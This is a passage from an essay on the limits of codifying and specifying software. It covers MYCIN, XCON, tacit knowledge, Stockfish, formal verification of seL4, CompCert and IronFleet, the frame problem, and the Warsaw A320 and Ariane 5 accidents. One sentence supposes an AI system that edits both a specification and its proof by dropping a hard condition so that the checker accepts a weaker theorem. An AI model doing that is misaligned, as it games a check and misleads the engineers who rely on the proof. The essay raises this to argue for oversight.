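| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN scored higher than all of them, but it beat the best by only two ratings out of 80, and Yu and colleagues call the small number of cases the study's main limitation. The result is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists working from a written summary, but weak evidence that it prescribed better.

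The written summary also matters, because whoever examined the patient and wrote the notes had already done the part of the work that requires looking at a sick person. In one case, an important clue was purpura, a rash of purple spots, which someone had noticed during the examination. MYCIN would have treated for the same disease without that clue, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid.

The study also shows that the result of a narrow task can be hard to check. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four evaluators had prescribed the same, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. It is easier to check whether a drug works against the organism that the laboratory eventually identifies, but the lowest-rated faculty specialist did better on that measure than the highest-rated one. When experts disagree, whoever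 writes the skill down as rules has to choose whose judgement to follow.

### XCON and the cost of keeping rules current

XCON, originally called R1, was an expert system that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure computers. A typical order contained about 90 components, such as cabinets, devices and cables, with many restrictions on how they could fit together. The first version that DEC received, in 1980, had about 750 rules. DEC soon found that it needed people trained in expert systems to correct and extend it.

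Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. At that size, about a dozen rules changed every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

XCON is evidence that people can write a commercially useful skill down as rules and rely on them for years. But it also shows that the rules may never be finished. DEC presumably had to change many of them because it kept changing its products. MYCIN would have faced a similar problem in medicine. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) explains that its knowledge base needed continual updating as journals reported new uses and side effects of drugs. For instance, physicians generally preferred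 nafcillin to the similar drug methicillin after reports linking methicillin to kidney inflammation. So a rule that correctly expressed an expert's skill could become bad advice within a year.

### The objection from tacit knowledge

The difficulties with XCON concern rules that people could state. But several philosophers have argued that much of a skilled person's knowledge is tacit, meaning that she can't put it into words.

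Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A person can memorise a chess manual and still play badly. Ryle also argued that acting intelligently cannot always require consulting a rule first. A person can consult rules well or badly, for example by choosing one that does not fit the situation. If consulting a rule well always required consulting another rule first, the person would never act.

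This argument is strong against one picture of how people think, but weaker against codification, because a computer doesn't have to decide how to apply its instructions. Engineers built the hardware so that each instruction has a fixed effect, and the regress ends there. A program could therefore produce the same results as a skilled person even if that person follows no rules.

Michael Polanyi summed up his own position in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that people can know more than they can tell. Someone can pick out a friend's face from a crowd without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), his example was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed:

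curvature ∝ 1/*v*²

A cyclist riding twice as fast needs to turn with only a quarter of the curvature to correct the same imbalance. Hardly any cyclists know this, and learning it would not help them ride, but an engineer could program the formula into a machine that balances. So even if people can't explain a skill they have, someone else may be able to discover its rules. Face recognition supports Polanyi's argument better, since programmers tried for decades to write rules for it, and machines became good at it only when researchers trained them on large numbers of photographs.

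Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus applied the objection to expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986). In their account, beginners follow rules and experts mostly don't. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain speed, whereas an experienced driver responds to the whole situation, including the sound of the engine, without thinking about it. If an interviewer asks the experienced driver for her rules, she will give the ones she learned as a beginner. The brothers concluded that systems built from such rules might be competent but would not match real experts.

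MYCIN's evaluation is evidence against this prediction, at least for prescribing from written summaries. The objection is more convincing for skills that depend on perception, and it correctly identifies a problem with interviewing experts. In *Knowledge Engineering*, MYCIN's developers call putting specialist knowledge into a program a "bottleneck". The engineer who interviews the expert knows much less about the subject, and the words an expert uses with a novice are probably inadequate for solving hard problems. Some experts also needed to see similar rules to write a new one, although the developers had assumed they could write each rule separately. This was largely because the experts found it hard to choose a certainty factor for a rule on its own.

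The developers' solution was a cycle in which the expert suggested a rule, and the engineer added it and reran old cases to see whether anything had gone wrong. If so, they discussed the problem and tried again. Otherwise the expert tried new cases until she disagreed with the system's advice, and they changed the rules again. They stopped when a substantial number of cases produced no problems.

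This method answers part of the objection because experts can often recognise bad advice even when they can't state the rule behind good advice. But it reveals only the gaps that appear in the cases somebody runs. The final rules are also partly the engineer's invention, and they may match the expert's decisions without describing how she makes them.

### Hand-written and learned judgement in chess

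Chess allows a more precise comparison, because programs can play thousands of games against each other. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second on average. Its evaluation function rated positions using about 8,000 features, which its engineers built into the hardware with help from grandmaster Joel Benjamin. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list this complex function among the reasons for the machine's success, along with special chess chips, parallel processing and methods for searching some lines of play more deeply.

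Deep Blue combined some codified chess knowledge with a method that people cannot use, which was to consider 200 million positions in a second. Chollet says that building it taught researchers little, if anything, about human thought. This is another answer to the objection from tacit knowledge, since programmers may be able to get the results of a skill without reproducing it. But it also means that only part of Deep Blue was a human skill turned into code.

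Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, shows how good hand-written judgement can be when people keep improving it. Its "classical" evaluation scored positions using chess concepts chosen by experts, and its developers tested and tuned it by having versions of the program play each other. In 2020 they introduced a small neural network, trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, to do the same job. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reported that the network made the program more than 80 Elo points stronger. Later networks increased the difference to about 250 points, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that reproduces Stockfish's documentation.

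The Elo formula converts a difference of *d* points into the share of the points that the stronger player should expect to score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 80 points gives 61%, and a lead of 250 gives 81%, where equal players would each score 50%.

The developers kept the old evaluation for almost three years in case it could still provide ideas for the network or the search, but it did not. According to the note that accompanied its deletion, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, it was "probably the best of its class" but had become unimportant for the program's strength. It made up about a quarter of the code. The developers removed it on 11 July 2023, according to the timestamp on a build listed as *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). The documentation gives the date as August, but the developers were already cleaning up after the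 removal on 13 July, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023).

Stockfish was already much stronger than any human player when it used its classical evaluation. Yet some of what makes a position good can evidently be learned from data more easily than people can write it down, even in a game with fixed rules and undisputed results. Stockfish still looks ahead with a conventional search procedure written by people, and the network rates the positions that the search reaches.

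### Where people still write the rules, and where machines do

Hand-written rules remain standard in many applications where people do not need the last few per cent of performance, or where they need to inspect the program. Lift dispatchers and industrial robots often use such rules. Tax software uses them to calculate what a person owes, and railway signalling uses them to prevent trains from receiving conflicting routes. Tax and signalling involve less tacit skill to extract, because legislators and engineers had stated most of the rules before anyone wrote a program.

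Readable rules no longer have to come from people. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for programs. People supply a starting program and an automatic test that scores each candidate. Language models propose changes to the code, the system tests each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One result was a short function for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The company said that the function recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that it had an advantage over a neural network because engineers could read it.

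Suppose engineers used such a system to improve the lift dispatcher. They might give it a simulated building and the mean wait as the score, and it might replace line 5 with this:

```
5  cost(car, call) = wait(car, call) + 1.4 x delay(car, call)
```

The engineers could read, check and change this formula, as they could any rule they had written themselves. But if a passenger asked why a delay to someone already waiting should count 1.4 times as much as the new caller's wait, the engineers could only answer that 1.4 scored better than the alternatives. MYCIN's threshold of 0.2 had a similar justification, although people had at least decided that MYCIN should have a threshold.

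The new line 5 is as explicit as the old one, but no lift attendant or engineer had this skill before the search found it, so it does not fit the view that narrow AI turns human skill into code. The engineers wrote only the simulation and the score. A mistake in either could lead the search to a formula that scores well in the simulation but works badly in the building. Holding the engineers responsible for that formula would require a different argument than holding them responsible for code they wrote line by line.

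## What does a proof that a program meets its specification establish?

MYCIN's developers could check its rules only against the cases they ran. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, covers every case, including those the engineers never thought of. It is the strongest support available for the claim that engineers can fully determine what a hand-written system does.

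### How a proof about a program works

Engineers write the specification in a formal logic, so that it has exactly one meaning. They also need a mathematical model of the program, which defines what each instruction does to the program's state. They then prove that every possible run of the modelled program satisfies the specification. A separate program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow, so it doesn't matter how the proof was found.

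Suppose the specification for the lift dispatcher is that no car ever tries to travel below floor 1 or above floor 8. For a car at floor *f*, this means that

1 ≤ *f* ≤ 8 at all times.

The dispatcher can run for years, so engineers cannot check its runs one by one. Instead they look for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the program preserves. The car starts at floor 1, so the statement is true at the start. The program moves a car up only if the car has a stop above it, and every stop is on a floor from 1 to 8. A car that is about to move up is therefore at floor 7 or lower. In the notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969:

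{*f* ≤ 7}  *f* := *f* + 1  {*f* ≤ 8}

This means that if *f* is at most 7 before the instruction runs, it is at most 8 afterwards. The same reasoning works for moving down. Since every step preserves the statement, it stays true however many people press buttons and in whatever order. The proof also relied on a second invariant, that every stop is on a floor from 1 to 8. Large programs need many such invariants, and finding them can take most of the effort.

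A dispatcher that never moves any car also meets this specification. Engineers therefore distinguish verification (checking that the program meets its specification) from validation (checking that the specification is the right one). In Jackson's terms, verification shows that the program satisfies *S*. Engineers can also prove that the requirement *R* follows from *S* and the domain assumptions *E*, if they write all three in logic. But they cannot prove that the brake on a real lift works as *E* describes, or that *R* is what the passengers want.

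### What undecidability rules out

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program computes, rather than how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Some people conclude from this that nobody can prove software correct.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program always returns 0. To find out whether a program *P* stops, someone could write a program that runs *P*, ignores the result and returns 0. This program always returns 0 if and only if *P* stops, so the algorithm would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

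The theorem is about methods that must work for every program, but an engineer needs a proof about only one, and she can write that program so that it is easy to reason about. Verification tools can also stop without an answer on a hard case or rely on help from a person. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas the dispatcher has finitely many states, and a tool could in principle check them all.

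Logic does limit what can be proved about some programs. For any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, there are programs that run forever although nobody can prove it from those axioms. An example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms. Programs that dispatch lifts or check drug doses are not like this. When engineers don't verify them, the reason is usually cost.

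### Three systems with proofs

An operating system's kernel has full control of the computer's hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code.

The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification set out what each operation does, an executable specification added the algorithms and data structures, and the third level was the C code itself. They proved that each of the two lower levels refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the level above does not allow. For each proof, they defined which states at the two levels correspond. They then showed that whenever the more detailed version takes a step from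 a corresponding state, the less detailed version can take a step that makes the states correspond again. The two proofs together show that the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including 9 spent on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The proof was 200,000 lines long and established more than 150 invariants. Earlier use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the code, and verification revealed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but even these could often crash the kernel or make it insecure.

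Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. They also left out the code that starts the kernel, which is why Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted only 7,500 lines of C as verified. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the compiled instructions correctly implement the C code, so users of some versions no longer have to trust the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, they still have to trust the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code, and make sure that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

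A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and a faulty one can make a correct program misbehave. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), the proof establishes that any translation CompCert completes has the same observable behaviour as the original program, provided the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that the proof had by then taken 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. Engineers now use CompCert in a safety platform for nuclear plants, where they strictly avoid the compiler's unproven extensions (*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, 2026).

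Railway engineers have used proofs for decades. In Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method, engineers start from an abstract specification and turn it into code through a series of refinements. At each step, a tool lists the statements they must prove. Matra Transport used the method for the safety-critical software of the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Engineers wrote about 115,000 lines in the B language, which became 86,000 lines of code. Software proved about 92% of the 27,800 statements automatically, and people guided the proofs of the rest. Behm and colleagues reported in *Météor* (1999) that testing after the proofs found no errors in this software. But people had written the abstract specification from ordinary requirements documents, so the proofs would not have revealed a mistaken requirement.

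### Where errors remained

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, lists three things people must trust when they rely on a proof: the formal models of parts such as the processor, the parts that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proof. Researchers have found errors in all three.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that one group tested CompCert, a partly verified compiler, and ten other compilers on randomly generated programs. The group found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Six of CompCert's bugs, all in a part that the proof did not cover, made it silently produce wrong code. In one case, it treated an always-true comparison as false. Other failures occurred because the formal model of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number, although a later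 tool rejected the resulting code. The testers found no errors in CompCert's optimisation stage, which had a proof, after about six years of processor time, but they had found errors in that stage of every other compiler.

Regehr, one of the testers, later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no errors. But GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof, made one error in the first million programs and none in the second. Heavy testing can therefore come close to proof on the kinds of program the testers generate, though it gives no guarantee about other kinds.

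Monniaux and Boulmé describe a more worrying type of error. CompCert's specification was wrong about which registers (small stores inside a processor) some operations overwrite. This apparently never caused wrong code, because CompCert did not keep lasting data in those registers. But if a developer had added a standard optimisation for certain processors, the compiler would have produced wrong code and every proof would still have succeeded.

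Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16. These systems store copies of the same data on several computers and must keep the copies consistent even if messages arrive late or a computer fails.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erases its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between loses data |
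| Specification | 2 | Nothing in the specification prevents the system from carrying out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the proving program crashes, another tool reports that verification succeeded |
| Protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | |

One of the 11 appeared while verified code was running. The developers had proved that a function built the correct list of missing entries, but the proof did not cover memory use, and the function used up the available memory if a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

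The repeated request is a clearer failure of specification. A network sometimes delivers the same message twice, and a customer who sends one payment does not want the bank to make two. IronFleet's code checked for duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the consistency property they had promised did not cover duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues agreed about what had been proved, but still count the omission as a bug because most people who build on such a system expect that protection.

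The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because these protocols are notoriously difficult to implement. In one year, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Similarly, the seL4 project reports that no one has found a functional correctness defect in its verified code since 2009, but its developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

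### Whether a proof can be about a machine

James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that nobody can prove how a physical computer will behave. A proof can be conclusive about an abstract machine, because the machine's behavior is fixed by definition. People know how a physical computer behaves only from experience, as they do with bridges. The computer's memory might fail or its processor might overheat.

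Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to protest, partly because they thought Fetzer had attacked a claim that people in the field did not make. His conclusion is correct, but it gives engineers little reason to stop writing proofs. The developers of seL4 accept that a cosmic ray could change memory and make their predictions false. They value the proof because it lets them check a short list of assumptions instead of inspecting thousands of lines of code.

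Engineers can also extend proofs to the hardware. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's circuit design follows a description of its instructions. People have to trust this description, which is about 700 lines long, unless they connect the proof to another one about the software. They must still trust models of the memory and the outside world, and a proof about the design does not show that a factory made the chip correctly.

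In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that every program acts in the world but depends on a model that leaves out most of it. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification, which is another description written by people. If both leave out the same thing, the proof will not reveal it. Smith's example was an American early-warning system that reported a missile attack in 1960 after its radar detected the rising moon. The system could have satisfied its specification and still raised that alarm.

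Smith's argument is a more serious objection than Fetzer's to the view that engineers can fully specify a system. More reliable hardware reduces the problem Fetzer described, but it doesn't fix an omission from the specification. Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic could call their result a proof that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third of the length of the C code and uses simpler concepts, which makes mistakes easier to find. This is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes that people can spot by reading, but it helps less with requirements that no reader would have thought to include.

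### A proven rule with adjustable caution

Even if nothing is missing, a proof can depend on values that people have to choose. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed rules for self-driving cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They called the approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of its rules sets the smallest safe distance *d* between a car and the one in front:

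*d* = max(0, *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *ρa*)²/(2*b*ₘᵢₙ) − *u*²/(2*b*ₘₐₓ))

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's speed. The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at *b*ₘₐₓ. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond and might accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b*ₘᵢₙ or harder until it stops.

The terms are distances that the two cars travel. The rear car covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*² before it responds, and by then its speed is *v* + *ρa*. A car that brakes at a rate *b* from a speed *s* needs a distance of *s*²/(2*b*) to stop, which gives the other two terms. If the gap is at least as large as the difference between the two cars' distances, the rear car stops before reaching the front car's final position. The cars also cannot collide earlier if *b*ₘₐₓ is at least as large as *b*ₘᵢₙ, because once the gap starts to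 shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3 m/s² and *b*ₘₐₓ = 8 m/s². If the designers set *b*ₘᵢₙ to 4 m/s², the distance is

15 + 0.375 + 124.0 − 56.25 ≈ 83 metres.

If they set it to 6 m/s², the third term falls to 82.7 and the distance to about 42 metres. The theorem is the same in both cases, and a proof checker would accept either value.

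The choice affects other people. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required distance, a motorway lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour with the larger gap and about 2,300 with the smaller one. But if the designers choose 6 and the rear car manages only 4 on a wet road, it could hit the stopped car in front at up to about 18 metres per second, or 65 km/h. The designers can measure how well cars brake on wet roads, but deciding how much traffic to give up for protection against a rare collision also requires a judgement about how much each matters.

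### Cheaper proofs and the work of specification

Software has been able to find proofs automatically for decades, and large language models can now write them too. Because a proof checker examines the result, an engineer does not have to trust the model that produced it. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave such models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically. The success rate was 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the person or model writing a proof usually has to supply more of the steps.

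In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream and that the challenge would become defining the specification correctly. The effort that went into seL4 supports his prediction. Klein and colleagues spent about 4 person-months on the abstract specification, a sixtieth of what they spent on the proof. If proofs took almost no effort, writing the specification would be a much larger share of the remaining work. Changing verified code would also take less work. When the team added one feature that changed less than 5% of the code, updating the proof took about a person-year.

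*VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, asked language models to write code, specifications and proofs in Lean. Here, by contrast, proof was the harder part for the best model, which wrote an adequate specification for about half of the tasks but succeeded in fewer than 5% of its proofs. However, these were small programming problems for which the researchers already knew the right answer, so they could test whether a specification allowed correct outputs and ruled out wrong ones. IronFleet's developers had no such answer to check when deciding whether to include duplicate requests.

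Automated proof could also hide problems that people used to find while working on proofs themselves. While proving that seL4's executable specification matched its abstract one, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design. Someone who struggles with a proof for weeks may realise that the specification is wrong. An AI system that can edit both the specification and the proof might instead remove a difficult condition, and the checker would accept the weaker theorem. Engineers would need to control changes to the specification and read each one.

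A proof about a design also does not carry over to code written separately. *Finding bugs in raft implementations*, a post by the software-testing company Antithesis, makes this point about Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, but programmers can still make false assumptions when they turn it into a product, and the post adds that such specifications are rarely complete.

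On the other hand, fast automatic proofs would let engineers test specifications routinely. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately damages a program and checks whether verification then fails. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. For one function in IronFleet, the tool needed about 8,000 attempts on average to disable the duplicate check without causing verification to fail. Applied to the lift dispatcher, the tool might delete the instruction that moves the cars and report that the program still passes, because the cars never leave floors 1 to 8. The engineers would immediately see that they had forgotten to require the lifts to move. They would be less likely to discover that they had forgotten the passenger in a wheelchair, because the tool can only remove what somebody had already put into the program.

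## Can engineers write down everything about the world that the system needs?

A proof that the lift dispatcher meets its specification is valid whatever the building is like. How long passengers actually wait also depends on facts about the building, and engineers have to supply those facts themselves. In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), Zave and Jackson wrote the relation between domain assumptions, specification and requirement as

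*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

where *K*, for knowledge, stands for the domain assumptions that Jackson elsewhere calls *E*. These must be consistent with *S*, because anything at all follows from a contradiction. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the relation to software students as a "validation formula".

### Deducing how long a passenger waits

Suppose the owner requires that an elevator car open its doors within two minutes for anyone who presses a landing button. The specification is the dispatcher's eight lines. The engineers assume that the cars obey the program and take 2 seconds to travel one floor, and that each stop takes at most 6 seconds.

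In the worst case, the assigned car has just left the caller's floor in the direction she wants to go. It may have to travel to that end of the shaft, then to the other end, and then back to her, which is at most 14 floors. A full round trip has 14 possible stops: one in each direction on floors 2 to 7, and one at each end. The car can therefore make at most 13 stops before it reaches her, so she waits no longer than

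14 × 2 + 13 × 6 = 106 seconds.

The requirement follows, with 14 seconds to spare. Then a tenant moves out, and the removal firm holds a car at floor 4 for three minutes while loading a wardrobe. A caller waiting for that car on floor 6 now waits more than two minutes. The program has run as written, and any proof about it is still valid. The requirement failed only because a stop took longer than 6 seconds.

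The engineers could make the dispatcher reassign a call when a car has not moved for 20 seconds. But the new program meets the requirement only if another car can reach the caller in time, which is a further assumption about the building. The engineers could also calculate how long stops can take before the original design misses the requirement. If every stop takes *t* seconds, the longest wait is 28 + 13*t* seconds, which stays within two minutes only if *t* is about 7 or less.

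Logic cannot check whether a term in a formula refers to the right thing in the building. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from Zave and Jackson, uses "designation" for an informal description of what a formal term refers to. For instance, the engineers must say whether a stop ends when the doors begin to close or when the car starts moving. If they measured one and used the other in the formula, the deduction would still be valid, but the promise to passengers could be false.

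### What an action leaves unchanged

AI researchers ran into similar difficulties when they tried to describe actions in logic. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified what they called the frame problem, which is that researchers have to specify what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

Suppose a planner for the lifts has a rule that if car 1 is at floor 3 and moves up, it will be at floor 4. This rule doesn't imply that car 2 is still at floor 7 or that the button on floor 6 is still lit. In ordinary program code, variables keep their values unless an instruction changes them, but logic has no such convention. If each of the three cars can move up, move down or open its doors, there are 9 actions. The 3 positions, 3 directions, 14 landing buttons and 24 buttons inside the cars make 44 facts. An engineer would have to consider 9 × 44 = 396 combinations of an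 action and a fact, and in nearly all of them the action leaves the fact unchanged.

One remedy is to assume that facts persist unless something changes them, but Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 that this assumption is harder to express in logic than it seems. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man. People expect the man to die, but the logics Hanks and McDermott examined also allowed a story in which the gun became unloaded during the wait and the man survived. Each story contained one exception to the assumption that facts persist, so the logics gave no basis for preferring the first.

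Raymond Reiter published an influential solution in 1991. Instead of describing what each action leaves alone, engineers write one rule for each fact, listing everything that can make it true or false. For a landing button, the rule is roughly:

```
the button is lit after an action if and only if
    the action was someone pressing it, or
    it was already lit and the action was not
    a car opening its doors at that floor
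```

The planner now needs 44 rules instead of 396. Other logics handle the gun example too. The technical problem is largely solved for systems with a known set of actions. Indirect effects need more work, since moving a car also moves everyone in it and whatever they are carrying. Researchers have methods for handling these effects, but someone still has to write down which things depend on which.

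Reiter's solution saves engineers from writing down what stays the same, but they must still know and list everything that can cause a change. If the list omits a cause, such as damp in the wiring lighting a button or a technician winding a car to another floor by hand, the rules give a false answer without any sign of an error.

Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor have used "frame problem" to mean the broader question of how a mind works out which of the things it knows are relevant to what it is doing. A lift dispatcher never has to work this out, because its designers decided in advance that button presses and car positions are relevant and that a wardrobe is not.

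### Conditions that nobody lists

The qualification problem, which McCarthy also named, is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed. In the standard example, turning the key starts a car only if there is fuel in the tank, the battery is charged and nobody has pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe. However long the list gets, someone can think of another condition. Similarly, pressing a lift button brings the lift only if the power is on, the cable is intact and no child has wedged a toy into the door track.

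McCarthy, Reiter and others developed logics that let a system draw conclusions by default. A rule might read "pressing the button brings a car unless something is abnormal", and the system assumes that nothing is abnormal until it has evidence to the contrary. Such reasoning is called non-monotonic because adding a fact can remove a conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic existing conclusions still follow when facts are added.

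These logics show how a system can act sensibly without a complete list of conditions, but not how it would find out about the exception. The dispatcher has no input for toys, so it could never withdraw the assumption that the doors will close. The 20-second timer is a better solution because it responds to toys, wardrobes and burnt-out motors without anyone having listed them. However, it only helps with problems that stop the car from moving, so a lift travelling normally to a floor full of smoke would not set it off.

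### When an aircraft counts as landed

Airliners slow down after landing with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reversers can be disastrous in the air. In 1991, one deployed on a Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. The Airbus A320 was already in service by then, and its designers had made the spoilers and reversers available only on the ground. They had to define "on the ground" by things that sensors can measure, and Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions they chose:

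```
spoilers may extend if
    both main landing gear struts are compressed
        (at least 6,300 kg on each), or
    the wheels on both sides turn faster than 72 knots

reversers may deploy if
    both main landing gear struts are compressed
```

These conditions were not demanding. Together, the two struts needed to carry only about a fifth of the aircraft's landing weight of 59 tonnes.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the left strut did not compress until 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers then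 began to work. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took another 4 seconds. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

The pilots had tried to brake immediately after the first contact, but they could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers. The software behaved as its designers had specified, but its definition of "on the ground" did not cover a fast landing on one set of wheels.

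The commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause, though it added that design features of the aircraft had also affected what the crew did. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more to stop, less than half the distance it covered between the two contacts. The delay therefore probably contributed a lot, though a landing at normal speed might also have ended safely.

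A looser definition would also have had risks. If one compressed strut had been enough, the spoilers would have come up sooner in Warsaw, but they might also have come up when an aircraft touched down lightly on one wheel and was about to climb away. The commission instead recommended considering a way for pilots to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency. Pilots could then correct the system when its definition fails, but they might also override it when the definition is right.

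### An assumption from an older rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996, because of an assumption that had been true of Ariane 4. Ariane 5 used practically the same inertial reference system as Ariane 4, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Part of the unit's software aligned it before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers let the alignment run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

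According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the alignment software converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might be too large for such a conversion. To keep the computer's workload below 80%, they protected only four of them, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

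This was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion failed in the backup unit and then, about a twentieth of a second later, in the active one, which ran the same software. Both units shut down, as their specification required after any such error. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

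The shutdown rule depended on a second assumption, that errors come from random hardware faults. A spare unit is a good defence against such faults because it is probably healthy, but it doesn't protect against a design error that both units share.

The missing facts were all ordinary ones. The project's partners knew the new rocket's trajectory but had jointly agreed to leave it out of the unit's requirements and specification. When investigators later ran the software in a simulation with the flight's actual trajectory, it failed in the same way. The inquiry board attributed the loss to errors in the specification and design of the software, but noted that the supplier had only followed the specification it received. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argued that the real faults lay in system engineering, including how the project had captured the requirements of the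 rocket and its environment. In either case, the loss shows how engineers can lose track of an assumption when they reuse a program, rather than a limit on what people can write down. For example, the source code did not include the reason three variables had no protection.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing

In 2018, a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system built by Uber hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The system was probably only partly hand-written. The car was travelling at about 45 mph at night, and the woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system recorded how it classified her and where it predicted she would go.

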